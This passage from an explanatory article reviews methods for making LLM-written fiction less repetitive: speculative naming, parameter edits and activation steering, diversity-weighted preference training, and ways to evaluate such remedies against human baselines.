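| Instruction to avoid clichéd names | +1.1 points | 22.8% | 46% | not given |
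| Ban on 20 names | −5.1 points | 7.9% | 20% | 1.3× |
| Names added in a second pass | −4.3 points | 10.2% | 39% | 3.0× |
| Reviewer | −6.0 points | 5.0% | 38% | 2.8× |
| Speculative naming, λ = 10 | −6.5 points | 3.4% | 44% | 3.3× |
| Speculative naming, strict | −6.7 points | 2.6% | 44% | 3.3× |

The increase after the general instruction was not statistically significant, but the instruction didn't help. Most of the benefit of speculative naming came from asking for several sets of names, which cut the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.8% even with no penalty. The running count helped with the most persistent names. Without it, Elara remained the most common name in one Qwen model's stories throughout a run of 209.

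The strict version's lead over the reviewer depends on whether surnames are counted. Mozo Quesada and colleagues treat Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names, and speculative naming produced far more surnames than the models normally use. Gemini's three most common names under the strict version were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane. Together they accounted for 21 characters, more than the 19 Zorions Gemini produced under the simple ban. When the researchers counted only first names, they found that the chance of a match was 1.0% for the strict version and 1.1% for the reviewer.

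Three readers, including the paper's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method produced each one. They preferred the strict version's names to the original ones in six of eight comparisons that had a winner, but judged the original stories more creative in seven of ten. Neither result is statistically significant.

Anyone who can write a program that sends requests to a model can use speculative naming, including with commercial models. However, it doesn't make plots more varied.

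### Changing a model's parameters

People who can download a model can also change how it works internally. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, did this without retraining. They ran pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", through six models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. For each parameter W_ij, they calculated an importance score,

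S_ij = Σ |W_ij| · |x_j|

where x_j is the input that the parameter multiplies and the sum runs over all tokens in the prompts. They selected the parameters that scored highly for the creative prompts but not for the others, then multiplied them by 1 + α, with α controlling the strength of the change.

The models first took the Divergent Association Task, which requires listing ten unrelated words. In the unmodified models, 25.5% of the words came from each model's ten most frequent. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families. The parameter changes reduced the share of the ten most frequent words to 15.3%.

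Activation steering reduced it to 18.9%. This method adds a numerical pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes, without changing its parameters. Schapiro and colleagues calculated the pattern from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring word lists.

The models suggested uses for everyday objects and invented game-show challenges. The table shows how much the average embedding similarity between answers fell. The gains were smaller on longer answers.

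| Task | Compared answers | Parameter changes | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | same model | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Uses for objects | different models | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Game-show challenges | same model | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Game-show challenges | different models | 6.3% | 2.5% |

These reductions are small compared with the gap between models and people. In Wenger and Kenett's experiment, the uses suggested by different people were about half as similar to one another as those suggested by different models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and embeddings.

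According to 720 raters, the parameter changes made answers more original and surprising but made the suggested uses of objects less useful. Steering reduced similarity between answers most for the uses of objects, but even there it didn't reliably make them more original.

The parameter changes also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 3 percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues tried to protect the parameters that mattered for MMLU, accuracy fell slightly further.

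### Training that rewards variety

A developer can instead make variety part of the training objective. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, adapted direct preference optimization (DPO) to give more weight to unusual stories. They used human stories from Reddit's writing forum, where many people answer the same prompt and readers vote on the results. Their loss for each pair of stories is

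L = −δ · log σ(β · m)

where m measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred story relative to the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. The new factor δ is based on how far the preferred story is, on average, from the other stories for the same prompt. The lowest δ for each prompt is 0, and the values add up to the number of stories.

Suppose three of four stories about a new king are equally close to the others, and the fourth, about a bear prince, is farther away. The three get a weight of 0 and the bear prince story gets a weight of 4. The model then learns nothing from pairs in which one of the three is the preferred story, however good that story is. This may explain why quality fell when Chung and colleagues allowed at most four stories per prompt. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but lost some of the extra variety.

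With the full dataset, the best 8-billion-parameter model had nearly the same variety of content as the human stories. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that variety rose 23% overall, while quality, as scored by a model trained to predict Reddit votes, fell 5%.

Five of the researchers also compared sets of four summarized stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the new model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and said it had the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. Training on many human stories per prompt may account for much of this difference, so the comparison with ordinary DPO on the same data is a better test of the weighting. In that comparison, they judged the new model's set more varied 62% of the time and less varied 26% of the time, with no significant difference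 in quality.

Newer methods reward variety in other ways. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, have a model write a group of answers and measure their variety with the determinant of a matrix of similarities. For two answers with similarity s, a simple version of this score is

1 − s²

which is 0 for identical answers, 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 1 for unrelated answers. The training objective combines the score with answer quality, so unrelated nonsense shouldn't do well.

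In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) teach a model to mark the parts of its answer where it should write more like a base model. People rated the results as more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes training a base model on more creative writing before using reinforcement learning.

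These methods require access to the model's parameters and enough computing power to train it, but users of the finished model don't need special prompts. Developers can also filter unwanted words out of training data, as OpenAI did with goblins, though they would need to check what the model uses instead.

### How to judge a remedy

Someone who publishes many stories should test a remedy on a large set of them, because a new default is easy to miss in a small set. If a remedy introduces a name that appears in 2% of stories, the chance of seeing that name in at least two stories is 6% in a sample of 20 and 91% in a sample of 200.

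The producer should count all names, settings and openings, not only those the remedy was meant to remove. Word counts and embeddings may miss some kinds of repetition. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve variety.

Producers also need a human baseline, preferably the same number of stories of similar length, written by different people from the same prompts. Without one, they can't tell whether the remedy has gone far enough or made the collection more varied than human writing. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say their strict method repeats names less often than human fiction does, and they recommend the milder penalty for a more natural result. They leave measuring the human rate to future work.

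*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) points out that most evaluations measure variety or quality separately. This is risky because incoherent stories can raise a variety score. Readers should compare stories produced using the remedy with the originals, without knowing which are which. The producer should then measure variety again after removing stories the readers consider unusable. If readers truly preferred the originals 60% of the time, the producer would need about 200 comparisons with a clear winner to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference.
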